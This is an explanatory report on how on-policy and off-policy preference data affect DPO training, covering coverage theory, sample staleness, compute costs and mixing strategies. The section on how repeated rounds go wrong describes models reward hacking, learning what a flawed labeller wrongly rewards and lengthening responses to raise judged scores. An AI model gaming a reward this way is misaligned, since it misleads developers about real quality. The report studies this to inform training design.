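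### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain both properties by distinguishing two ways of approaching the ideal policy. A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as a type of response that a model writes especially often. A mode-covering objective pushes the policy to give some probability to every good response, while a mode-seeking objective pushes it to concentrate on a few of them.

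The difference comes from the direction of the KL divergence. The forward KL divergence averages over the ideal policy's responses, so it becomes very large if the model almost never writes something the ideal policy writes often. The reverse KL divergence, which RLHF's penalty uses, becomes large when the model writes responses the ideal policy would avoid, but it can stay small even if the model misses some good responses. A model that can represent the ideal policy should eventually reach it either way, but training usually stops earlier, so the order in which the model learns things matters.

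If each response has its own adjustable score, one small training step changes that score in proportion to

- forward KL: q − p
- reverse KL: p · (log(q/p) + KL(p‖q))

where p is the response's current probability and q is its probability under the ideal policy. Suppose the ideal policy writes A and B equally often, but the current model writes A fairly often and B rarely.

| Response | Current probability | Ideal probability | Change in score, forward KL | Change in score, reverse KL |
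|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 45% | +0.15 | +0.47 |
| B | 1% | 45% | +0.44 | +0.05 |
| All others | 69% | 10% | −0.59 | −0.52 |

Minimizing forward KL mostly pushes up B, the good response the model is missing. Minimizing reverse KL pushes up almost only A, because the current probability p multiplies its whole update.

On-policy reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence. With the reward written in terms of the ideal policy π*, as in DPO's derivation, the average reward minus the KL penalty becomes

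β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained, so maximising the expression means minimising KL(π‖π*). Fine-tuning on a fixed set of samples, with more weight on the better ones, instead minimises a forward KL divergence.

The argument for calling DPO mode-seeking is looser. DPO doesn't minimise the reverse KL divergence, but the squeezing effect also favours responses that are already likely. Tajwar and colleagues prove that for any model there are pairs for which training with a negative gradient widens the margin at least as fast as training without one. They also prove that the negative gradient makes the chosen response more likely if the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses do not point in similar directions. But Chen and colleagues found that these gradients usually do point in similar directions, so the second result often won't apply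 to real pairs.

The likelihoods that Tajwar and colleagues measured fit this caution. When they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They suggest that UltraFeedback's responses differ more because they come from models of different ability, and that a larger model can separate them better. The two runs differ in both dataset and model, so they don't show which matters more.

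Mode-seeking behaviour explains why a model can quickly commit to good responses it already writes fairly often, but it doesn't fully explain why on-policy sampling helped most when the reward peaked at the rare token 70. A rare response, like B in the table, gets only a small push under reverse KL until the model begins to write it more often. Explaining the benefit for rare responses requires following how the model's samples change during training.

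### Why each round can be more informative than the last

*The Importance of Online Data* had already analysed preference training in terms of coverage, but most earlier theory treated coverage as a fixed property of the starting model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study how it changes between rounds. According to their coverage improvement principle, each round moves the model closer to the ideal policy, so its next samples contain more useful comparisons and the following update is more accurate.

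A pair provides information about a trait only if the two responses differ in it. Suppose the ideal policy shows its working in half of its answers to a mathematics problem, while the starting model does so in 1%. Only about 2% of pairs sampled from the starting model will differ in this trait, and the rest are useless for learning whether labellers value it.

| How often the sampling model shows its working | Pairs that differ in this trait | Coverage number |
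|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 25 |
| 10% | 18% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 42% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |

The coverage number is the variance of the trait in the ideal policy's responses divided by its variance in the sampling model's responses. A large number means poor coverage. A yes-or-no trait that appears with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the number in the top row is 0.25 / 0.0099, or about 25. With many traits, Kim and colleagues take the largest ratio over all traits and combinations of traits. If one round raises the trait's frequency in the model's responses from 1% to 10%, the next batch contains nine times as many informative pairs.

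The proof turns this into a recursion. Let r be the distance between the parameters of the model in training and those of the ideal policy. After a round with n pairs, r² is at most a constant times C/n, where C is the largest coverage number among models at least as close to the ideal policy as the current one. C never exceeds e^(2r), so a smaller distance guarantees better coverage in the next round.

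In the table below, the starting distance is 2.3, which gives a coverage number of 100. The batch size makes r² equal to C/100 after a round. The last column shows what happens if the starting model writes every batch and the developer trains on all of them together.

| Round | Coverage number of the sampling model | Distance after the round, fresh samples | Distance, all samples from the starting model |
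|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The starting model would have to generate about 80 batches to reach the distance that fresh sampling reaches in four or five. Fresh sampling also levels off, because batch size limits accuracy once coverage is good. The batches must also be large enough for the proof to guarantee progress. If they were a sixth of the size, the bound after the first round would be 2.4, no better than the starting distance.

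Kim and colleagues show that, if the coverage number grows fast enough with distance, a developer can save data by starting with a large batch, shrinking the batches over the next few rounds, and finishing with another large one. The first batch has to be large to overcome poor coverage, and the last to provide precision.

### How much data fresh sampling saves

Kim and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the starting model needs, in the worst case, at least about C/ε² pairs to get within a distance ε of the ideal policy. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 1,000,000 pairs, ignoring constants.

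In the paper's full result, the number of pairs on-policy DPO needs is the larger of two terms, C · ln(1/ε) and R²/ε², where R is a bound on the distance between the starting model and the ideal policy. The introduction gives only the first term, which depends on coverage and is about 460 pairs in the same case. A coverage number of 100 requires R to be at least 2.3, so the second term is at least 53,000 pairs. On-policy DPO therefore reduces the number of pairs by a factor of at most about 19 compared with off-policy DPO in this example, rather than the factor of about 2,000 implied by the first term alone.

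The saving is much larger when the starting model covers the ideal policy very badly. When ε is small, the saving is roughly C/R². In one construction that Kim and colleagues use for the offline limit, C grows like e^R, so R = 10 gives a coverage number C of about 22,000 and a saving of about 220-fold. With C = 100, the same construction gives only about a fivefold saving.

These numbers don't predict how many pairs a developer needs, because the dropped constants are huge. With just ten features, a coverage number of 100 and a target of halving the distance in each of five rounds, the theorem's formula gives about three billion pairs per round, whereas UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts. The theorem is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for choosing a dataset size.

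It also depends on several assumptions:

- **Linear softmax policies.** Training can change the starting model only by reweighting its responses according to a fixed list of features, and the ideal policy must be reachable in this way. A real language model changes its internal features as it trains.
- **An exact labeller.** Labels must follow the Bradley-Terry assumption with the true rewards. With a biased labeller, the model converges to that labeller's preferences.
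- **Large batches and complete training.** Each batch must exceed a threshold that depends on coverage, and each round must find the exact minimum of the DPO loss, which real training rarely does.
- **Variation in the ideal policy.** Its responses must vary in every feature, and the coverage number must grow with distance in a regular way. Kim and colleagues consider the second condition mild, because an upper bound that meets it always exists.

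The proof also keeps the original reference model in every round. If each new model becomes the next reference, the effect of the reward accumulates. Suppose two responses start equally likely and the ideal policy writes the better one 73% of the time. With a moving reference and perfect training in each round, the model would write it 95% of the time after three rounds and over 99% after five. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* updated the reference between rounds, so the theorem doesn't cover its experiment.

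### What happened with language models

Kim and colleagues tested their theory on summaries of Reddit posts and on general chat. For the summaries, they started from a fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote two summaries per post and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled them. The comparison model made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the model trained on fresh pairs kept improving, while the comparison model stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass.

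The repeated pairs are called off-policy, but the starting model generated them. The experiment therefore compares fresh samples with old ones from the same source. The model with fresh pairs was also trained on five times as many different summaries, so part of its advantage may come from having more data.

For general chat, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as labeller. They compared DPO, REBEL and two methods of their own, PDFR and RDRC. REBEL trains the model so that differences in its log-probabilities match differences in reward, and it uses the previous round's model as the reference. PDFR trains on the reward model's estimated chance that one response is better, instead of a yes-or-no label, and it keeps the original reference. RDRC is a version of REBEL that subtracts the reward the model has already learned. The table gives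 length-controlled win rates. The model scored 31.97% before training.

| Method | Off-policy, after the last pass | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.26% | 39.83% | 43.16% | 45.44% | – | – |
| PDFR | 36.45% | 37.89% | 41.38% | 43.99% | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.85% | 40.84% | 43.02% | 43.81% | 43.63% | 42.90% |
| RDRC | – | 39.02% | 42.16% | 42.67% | 43.90% | 44.07% |

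On-policy DPO was behind off-policy DPO after its first round but finished about four points ahead after the same number of passes. That lead is suggestive, since scores near 44% have a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. However, off-policy DPO did better on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions (57.16 versus 55.54), and was about a point ahead on ARC, a set of school science questions.

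REBEL got worse after its third round, as Kim and colleagues had predicted for a method with a moving reference. But the drop from 43.81% to 42.90% is within the standard error, and it came after the three rounds that REBEL's developers recommend. RDRC kept improving, but its best score was only 0.26 points above REBEL's best. These results are compatible with the predicted collapse but provide little evidence for it.

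DPO's gains shrank from 7.9 points in the first round to 3.3 in the second and 2.3 in the third. The theory predicts that gains will shrink as the model approaches the ideal policy, but almost any account of training would predict the same. A stronger test would measure whether the two responses in a pair differ more often in traits that labellers value with each round. Kim and colleagues did not measure coverage in their language models.

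### When another model's samples cover more

Kim and colleagues note that if a different language model wrote the responses, its coverage number replaces the starting model's in the offline limit. If the recursion above also applies to such data, one batch from an outside model with a coverage number of 2 would bring the distance down to 0.14, while self-sampling needs three rounds to get that close. An outside model with a coverage number of 50 would be of little use, because the trained model's own samples are already better after one round.

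The best source can therefore change during training. In the example, the coverage number of the model's own samples falls from 100 to 7.4 and then to 1.7. An outside dataset with a coverage number of 5 would be better for the first two rounds and worse from the third. This matches the order that worked best for Zephyr, which gained more from UltraFeedback at first and more from its own responses later.

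Coverage is also different from quality, which may be why Zephyr at first gained more from UltraFeedback than from Llama's better responses. Differences in coverage would explain that result without a separate rule about stages, but nobody has measured coverage for those datasets.

The same reasoning suggests that self-sampling can become less useful when a model is nearly perfect in some respect. If it shows its working in 90% of answers, only 18% of its pairs differ in that trait, compared with 50% in a pool where half the answers show working. Razin and colleagues saw a similar problem when chat models that were already cautious produced pairs in which both answers were refusals.

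An outside model that writes excellent answers can still have poor coverage, because the ideal policy may rarely write such answers if the reference model almost never does.

In reinforcement learning, training only on a model's own samples can fail when the model rarely produces a correct solution. *PrefixRL*, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), instead trains a model to finish partial solutions taken from off-policy data. If a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, but given 19 correct steps it would finish half the time. *Reuse your FLOPs* proves that in some cases the number of samples needed grows exponentially with solution length for ordinary on-policy training, but only polynomially for training from partial solutions. The proof doesn't cover DPO, but DPO on a model's own samples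 also can't learn from a correct solution that the model never samples.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, similarly describes online preference training as reshaping the responses a model already produces more than adding new kinds of response.

Self-sampling may not always improve coverage. Kim and colleagues' proof rules out a loss of coverage only when the batches are large enough and its other assumptions hold. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) examines which algorithms avoid "coverage collapse", in which the resources needed to learn can't be bounded in terms of the starting model's coverage. It focuses on online methods such as PPO, so its results don't transfer directly to DPO. Bounds of this kind already exist for two simpler approaches, picking the best of several samples and fine-tuning on the starting model's highest-reward samples.

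Kim and colleagues also designed a sampler that doesn't depend on the starting model's coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed distribution, chosen before training so that its responses vary as evenly as possible across the features. In theory, two rounds are enough. Finding that distribution requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt over all its possible responses, and they didn't use the sampler in their language-model experiments.

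## How recent must self-generated samples be, and what do they cost?

DPO works well with samples that are a few updates old, and larger models tolerate even older ones. Drawing new samples between rounds still helps. In the best-controlled comparison, sampling from the latest model instead of the starting one raised win rates by four to five points after three rounds. But repeated rounds give a model more chances to exploit a flawed labeller, and each round requires generating and scoring new responses.

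### One loop, run at different speeds

One-shot, iterative and online DPO all use the same four steps:

1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Have the labeller score or rank them, and form pairs.
3. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss.
4. Decide whether the trained model becomes the new reference model, then return to the first step.

One-shot DPO goes through the loop once, iterative DPO a few times, and online DPO once per update.

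*OffSeeker*, the one-shot example, started from an SFT version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A stronger language model scored each research attempt for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. DPO on the resulting 21,000 pairs, with the SFT model as a fixed reference, raised scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The reported training details are inconsistent, because a single pass over 21,000 pairs in batches of 512 takes about 41 steps, but the developers report choosing the model from step 200.

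*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early example of iterative DPO. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B for three rounds, using the model to judge its own responses. They wanted a labeller that would improve along with the model, unlike a frozen reward model. The final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

Meta also used rounds for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best checkpoint of the previous round, and used a reward model to pick the best one. They added that response to the SFT data, so this procedure produced new examples to imitate rather than DPO pairs.

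Training in rounds doesn't always use newly generated data. *AIPO* (2024) describes sDPO, which splits an existing preference dataset into parts and trains on them one after another. It also describes a Mistral model from the company Snorkel that generated several new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, from which PairRM chose the best and worst for DPO.

The main example of online DPO here is *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024), whose loss uses the starting model as the reference throughout. Two further experiments compare fresh samples with older ones, one in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) and the other in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

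| Experiment | Candidates per prompt | Labeller | New samples | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OffSeeker* | At least 4 | Language model | Once | Kept |
| Jin and colleagues | 10 | Word overlap with the user's own text | Once, or after every pass | Kept in the one-shot version |
| *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* | 2 | PairRM | Each round, for two rounds | Renewed |
| Shi and colleagues | 2 | Reward model | Each round, for three rounds | Kept |
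| Noukhovitch and colleagues | 2 or 4 | Reward model, or a check of the answer | Every 1 to 64 updates | Kept |

### How many updates old can a sample be?

Noukhovitch and colleagues measured staleness directly. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts for 256 updates, each on 512 examples. They generated N batches at once, instead of one at a time, and trained on them in turn, so the first batch was up to date and the last was N − 1 updates old.

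| N | Age of the oldest batch, in updates | Times the model writes new samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 256 | PPO does best of the methods tested |
| 4 | 3 | 64 | Online DPO does better than PPO |
| 64 | 63 | 4 | Of the methods tested on the smallest model, only online DPO still learns a reasonable amount |

With N = 64, the procedure is close to iterative DPO with four rounds, so these results are also evidence of how much developers lose by training in rounds instead of fully online.

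PPO got worse as N grew, although N = 2 was almost as good as N = 1. Stale data slowed PPO's progress along the trade-off between win rate and drift from the starting model, but didn't change the trade-off itself. In an appendix experiment, Tang and colleagues partly shuffled the data from an online run, and the outcome also suggests that staler data gives worse results.

Online DPO's advantage could have come from using two responses per prompt, while PPO uses one. To test this, Noukhovitch and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only the better of two sampled responses. This method lost much more performance with stale data than online DPO did, which suggests that the contrast between the responses helps.

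Training was also more robust to stale samples with a larger model. Some runs of the 410-million-parameter model with N = 16 and N = 32 ended far from the best result, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model ended close to it even with N = 64. Using a larger reward model did not make training more robust.

These results come from short summaries, and the number of updates is only a proxy for how far the model has moved, since sixty-three small updates may change a model less than ten large ones. The safe age for a sample could therefore be quite different in another project.

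Reinforcement learning methods that score single responses can be much more sensitive to stale samples. GRPO, for example, samples a group of responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO collapsed at a staleness setting of 32, where 0 means that generation and training alternate. At 16, with Qwen3-8B, even methods designed for stale data scored four to five points below training on fresh data, though the paper's own method came close to matching it.

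*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to importance weights. These weights correct for changes in the model since it wrote a response by multiplying the response's influence by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. Small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long response. If each token in a 300-token response becomes 1.01 times as likely, the response gets a weight of about 20. A batch with nine responses of weight 1 and one of weight 20 is equivalent to only about two equally weighted responses, because the one with weight 20 dominates.

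The DPO loss has no importance weights, so it avoids this problem. A pair's label remains valid after the model changes, but the model may learn less from the pair about the responses it now writes.

Some staleness is unavoidable when generation and training run at the same time. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) notes that the model keeps changing while a response is being written and while the finished response waits for training. In AReaL, one of the systems the paper describes, different parts of a response can come from different versions of the model. When too many samples are waiting, the paper's own method discards samples based on their staleness.

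### Fresh rounds against repeated sampling from the starting model

The experiment by Shi and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of sample recency. Every method used three rounds of training on the same 10,000 prompts, with new responses in each round and labels from one reward model. The methods differed in which model wrote the responses. The starting model was Alpaca-7B for Safe-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama-type model for Iterative-Prompt, a set of general instructions.

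| Method | Model that writes the two responses | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO | Starting model for both | 70.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| On-policy DPO | Current model for both | 71.0% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Hybrid | Current model and starting model | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 82.1% |
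| DPO-Mix-P | Mixtures of the two models | 71.9% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

After three rounds, sampling both responses from the current model gave a higher win rate against the starting model than sampling both from the starting model, by 5.0 percentage points on Safe-RLHF and 4.5 on Iterative-Prompt. The win rates come from about 2,000 test prompts, and both gaps are well above the variation between three training runs. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the method that sampled from the starting model also received new responses each round, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

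However, the same reward model labelled the pairs and decided the wins, so part of the gain may reflect how well each method learned that model's preferences, including its mistakes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the models on open benchmarks.

They also give a theoretical reason for sampling from the current model. They prove that its shortfall from the ideal policy is at most the average error in its reward differences over pairs with one response from the ideal policy and one from the current model. Errors on responses that neither is likely to generate therefore matter little, and the pairs that matter change as training changes the model.

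DPO-Mix-P samples pairs more often when the model already assigns them a large reward difference, because DPO corrects errors on those pairs more weakly. DPO's correction depends on the gap between the labellers' probability of preferring one response and the probability implied by the model, which is σ of the reward difference. As that difference grows, σ flattens. At a difference of 3, it is about 5.5 times flatter than at 0, so an error of the same size in the reward difference produces a much smaller correction.

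In an idealised setting, where each response has its own adjustable score and the gradient is exact, DPO-Mix-P learns much faster than uniform sampling. After four steps, the theory guarantees an error of at most 0.12 with uniform sampling and 0.0006 with DPO-Mix-P. With noisy gradients, the guarantee is weaker and requires discarding some of the sampled pairs.

Nobody can sample uniformly from every possible response, so the practical version uses the current model π and the reference model π_ref. Some pairs consist of two ordinary samples from the current model. In the rest, the first response comes from a distribution proportional to π^1.5 · π_ref^−0.5, which exaggerates the changes made by training. The second comes from one proportional to π^0.5 · π_ref^0.5, which is halfway between the two models. The labeller still decides which response in each pair is better. For example, if the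 reference model writes responses A and B equally often and the current model writes A 70% of the time, the first distribution gives A 78% of the time and the second gives it 60% of the time.

DPO-Mix-P beat on-policy DPO by 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF but by only 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, a difference within the variation between runs. The proportions of mixed-distribution pairs also appear to be swapped between the two datasets. The paper's formula gives about 96% for Safe-RLHF and 61% for Iterative-Prompt, but Shi and colleagues used 70% and 100%. Correcting this might improve or worsen the results.

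Fresh samples don't help in every setting. Jin and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B to write in the style of particular users, and found no clear advantage in regenerating the preference pairs after every pass through the data instead of keeping one fixed set. On one dataset, the fixed set gave nearly the best result after two passes. They conclude that repeated selection may make training less stable.

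That experiment used only a few thousand prompts per dataset, and the labeller scored responses by their word overlap with a text the user had already written. Because this target is fixed, the pairs may stay informative for longer than they would in open-ended chat.

### How repeated rounds go wrong

Each round of sampling and labelling gives the model another chance to learn whatever the labeller wrongly rewards. The usual sign is that the labeller's scores keep rising while independent evaluations stop improving or get worse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes this reward hacking in self-rewarding models to the judge not improving along with the responses.

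A separate, stronger evaluator can reveal errors that a model learns from its labeller. Noukhovitch and colleagues labelled their summarisation pairs with a small reward model and evaluated the results with a 6.7-billion-parameter model, whose judgements they treated as the truth. With a larger labeller, the trained model reached the same win rate with less drift from its starting point. Shi and colleagues used one reward model for both labelling and evaluation, so their experiment can't detect these errors.

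Training the judge along with the model helps only for a while. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a single model writes responses, judges them, and judges its own judgments. It then trains on pairs of better and worse judgments as well as pairs of responses. The table shows how often the judge agreed with human preferences in each round, by one of the paper's two measures.

| Round | Self-rewarding with length control | Meta-rewarding |
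|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.04% | 57.73% |
| 2 | 64.14% | 66.64% |
| 3 | 60.23% | 63.35% |
| 4 | 61.48% | 62.96% |

Both judges were most accurate in the second round, though the self-rewarding judge's small differences between rounds could be noise. The meta-rewarding judge gained nearly nine points in the second round and then lost more than three.

Tasks with answers that a program can check avoid much of the problem. Noukhovitch and colleagues used online DPO to train Rho-1B, a small language model, on grade-school mathematics, and labelled a response correct only if its final answer matched the known one. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 52.2%. *Tulu 3* reports that continuing to train a Tulu 3 model with online DPO on mathematics produced little or no gain on GSM8K after 200,000 training examples and a worse score on MATH, although Ai2's developers tried several sampling temperatures and KL penalties.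 The developers suggest that a different reward model might help. Their model had also already been trained with DPO, so it may have had less left to learn.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods performed poorly in mathematics, and proposes having the model judge individual reasoning steps.

If the labeller slightly prefers long responses, each round can lengthen the next round's candidates. In the chat experiment by Noukhovitch and colleagues, the average response grew from 198 tokens before online DPO to 286 after. The model's win rate against human-written answers, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 31.8% to 57.2%. Some of that gain may come from length, since the reward model was also trained on GPT-4o's preferences and the researchers report no correction for length.

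Developers can limit growth in response length by discarding pairs whose chosen response is too long. For the first round of their self-rewarding baseline, the Meta-Rewarding researchers excluded chosen responses of more than 2,500 characters. The baseline's average response length then stayed about the same over four rounds, at 1,576 characters in the first and 1,539 in the last.

As a model becomes more confident, two samples are more likely to be nearly the same, and the labeller has less to compare. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) includes an extreme case in which the model's reward for a response is the log of its own probability, and the current model becomes the reference in every round. If this reward goes into the formula for DPO's ideal policy with β = 1, each round squares every probability and rescales the results.

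| Round | Response A | Response B | Response C | Pairs with two different responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 62% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 24% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 3% |

The model ends up assigning nearly all probability to A, whether or not A is the best response. A real labeller adds outside information, so the collapse should be slower and may favour a better response. Keeping the original reference model, as Kim and colleagues do in their proof, also limits the collapse. Sampling more candidates raises the chance that a pair contains a useful difference, but takes more computation.

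### What fresh samples cost

For 60,000 prompts, about as many as in UltraFeedback, one round with four 500-token responses per prompt requires generating 120 million tokens and scoring 240,000 responses. A ready-made dataset requires no new generation or scoring. Only the best and worst responses to each prompt go into the pairs, so training uses half of the generated tokens.

| Procedure | Tokens generated, one training run | Responses scored, one training run | Tokens generated, ten runs with different settings |
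|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made dataset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-shot | 120 million | 240,000 | 120 million |
| Iterative, three rounds | 360 million | 720,000 | 2.5 billion |
| Online, one pass over the prompts | 120 million | 240,000 | 1.2 billion |

Online DPO doesn't need more generated text than one-shot DPO for a single run. But when developers try several values of β or the learning rate, they can reuse one-shot samples for every run, while each online run needs new ones. The figure for iterative DPO assumes that all ten runs share the first round's samples.

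Scoring can also be expensive. A reward model needs only one pass over each response, but using a strong commercial model as the judge means paying for every call. At the price of the GPT-4o judgments used for the Tulu 3 pairs, each round of relabelling could cost thousands of dollars.

Training an agent adds the cost of its tool use. The OffSeeker developers spent about $350 on web searches for 50 steps of GRPO, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs. They list the search cost of their own offline training as zero, but this excludes the searches made to generate the data. To produce 21,000 pairs at no more than four per task, the model needed at least 5,250 tasks with at least four attempts each. Those attempts would cost at least $315 if each used 15 searches, the number the developers assume per task elsewhere, at their assumed price of $1 per thousand. Offline training saves money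 mainly because the attempts can be reused whenever training changes.

Cheaper training may also result in lower performance. DPO raised OffSeeker's score on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult web-search questions in Chinese, by 2.4 points. In the same table, reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter agent's score by 15.8 points and lowered a 9-billion-parameter agent's score by 0.6. The agents differ in too many ways for these results to show how much fresh samples contributed.

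Online training also wastes hardware if generation and training alternate. Noukhovitch and colleagues avoided this by generating the next batch while the model trained on the previous one, so each batch came from a version of the model that was one step old. Their chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used one GPU to generate text and seven to train.

| Task | Score, taking turns | Score, running together | Time, taking turns | Time, running together |
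|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 57.2% | 230 | 142 |
| Grade-school mathematics, Rho-1B | 52.2% | 52.6% | 218 | 129 |

The times for mathematics are in minutes, and those for chat probably are too. Running the two jobs together cut the time by 38% for chat and 41% for mathematics without lowering the score.

When training is slower than generation, a developer can use the spare generation capacity to sample more responses per prompt. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that choosing the best and worst of four summaries, instead of sampling only two, roughly doubled the reward gap within a pair. This let them reach the same win rate in half the training steps, though the model drifted further from its starting point. The total number of responses generated stayed the same, because each step used twice as many. When generation was slower, training two or three times on each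 batch raised the win rate per sample for the smaller models, again with more drift.

Sampling more candidates is worth the compute only if the labeller can tell which ones are better. Ai2's developers also tried Meta's Llama 3 method of fine-tuning on the best of many sampled responses, and found that the gains were minimal for the compute required. They observed that publicly available models can struggle to pick the best response.

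## Should the two kinds of pair be mixed?

Training on a mixture of on-policy and off-policy pairs has usually worked better than training on either alone, though the size of the gain depends heavily on the model. Putting an on-policy and an off-policy response in the same pair is riskier, especially if nobody checks which is better, because the model can learn to tell the two sources apart instead of learning what makes a response good.

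Developers combine the two sources in four main ways:

| Approach | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mix whole pairs | Some pairs come from the model in training and others from outside | SimpleMix |
| Pair one response from each source | An outside response is usually the chosen one, and the model's own is the rejected one | GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own |
| Reweight off-policy pairs | A pair counts for more if the model would be likely to write its responses | WPO |
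| Add an on-policy penalty | Off-policy pairs supply the preferences, and the model's own unlabelled samples limit its drift | HyPO |

### Mixing whole pairs

SimpleMix runs ordinary DPO on data that is half on-policy and half off-policy. Li and Khashabi tested it in the four settings where the two sources had given nearly equal results, using the same number of pairs in every run. They also tested HyPO and DPO-Mix-P, which samples from blends of the current and starting models. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

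| Starting model | Dataset | Off-policy DPO | On-policy DPO | HyPO | DPO-Mix-P | SimpleMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback | 14.23% | 15.17% | 18.11% | 17.25% | 20.64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 27.87% | 27.28% | 27.91% | 27.79% | 29.41% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | HelpSteer2 | 14.74% | 15.26% | 18.19% | 17.75% | 21.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.81% | 25.09% | 27.15% | 27.11% | 29.12% |

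SimpleMix scored highest in all four settings. Li and Khashabi report that it beat single-source DPO by an average of 6.03 points, and HyPO and DPO-Mix-P by 3.05, but these figures match only the averages for the two Tulu settings. Over all four settings, the average gains are about 4.5 and 2.4 points. For Llama on UltraFeedback, SimpleMix beat the better single source by only 1.5 points, about the standard error of one score.

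SimpleMix's average score on the eight benchmarks that need no AI judge was 0.35 to 1.12 points higher than that of the better single source. The largest gain was for Tulu on UltraFeedback, mostly because SimpleMix barely changed its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, while either source alone lowered it by about five points.

Li and Khashabi describe the training data as the union of the on-policy and off-policy sets, which implies that both responses in a pair come from the same source. But they also write that the chosen and rejected responses come from either source with equal probability, which could produce some pairs with one response from each.

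They then varied the on-policy share while keeping the number of pairs fixed. On UltraFeedback, an even split gave the highest win rate for both models. The win rate rose further when they kept only the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest rewards and added an equal number of on-policy pairs, even though this training set had about 48,000 pairs instead of 60,000.

UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, but variety alone does not seem to explain their benefit. Variety seems to help only if the responses are also good. Li and Khashabi tested more varied responses from Llama itself, which had average rewards between −9.44 and −10.77, compared with −3.39 for the responses in the mixture. Every model trained on them scored below the starting model on the eight benchmarks.

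SimpleMix scored higher than either on-policy or off-policy pairs alone. Li and Khashabi's explanation is that the two sources help with different tasks, but a compromise between them would normally score somewhere in between.

This may be because each kind of pair covers differences that the other shows less often. Suppose the model's own pairs differ in correctness 50% of the time but in vividness only 2% of the time, while outside pairs differ in correctness 10% of the time and in vividness 40% of the time.

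| 60,000 training pairs | Pairs that differ in correctness | Pairs that differ in vividness |
|---|---|---|
| All on-policy | 30,000 | 1,200 |
| All off-policy | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Half of each | 18,000 | 12,600 |

Extra pairs about the same trait become less useful as they accumulate. A model trained on 18,000 pairs about correctness may learn nearly as much about it as a model trained on 30,000, and it also learns about vividness from its other pairs. Li and Khashabi didn't measure whether real on-policy and off-policy pairs differ this much.

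### Using the model's own responses as the rejected ones

Pan and colleagues tested smaller amounts of on-policy data. They sampled rejected responses from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the model being trained, and mixed them into UltraFeedback data so that 10% or 20% was on-policy. They did this with two sets of pairs, one with high-quality chosen responses and one with much worse ones.

| Chosen responses | On-policy share | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
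|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0% | 34.5% | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| High quality | 10% | 39.4% | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| High quality | 20% | 39.2% | 81.9 | 56.4 |
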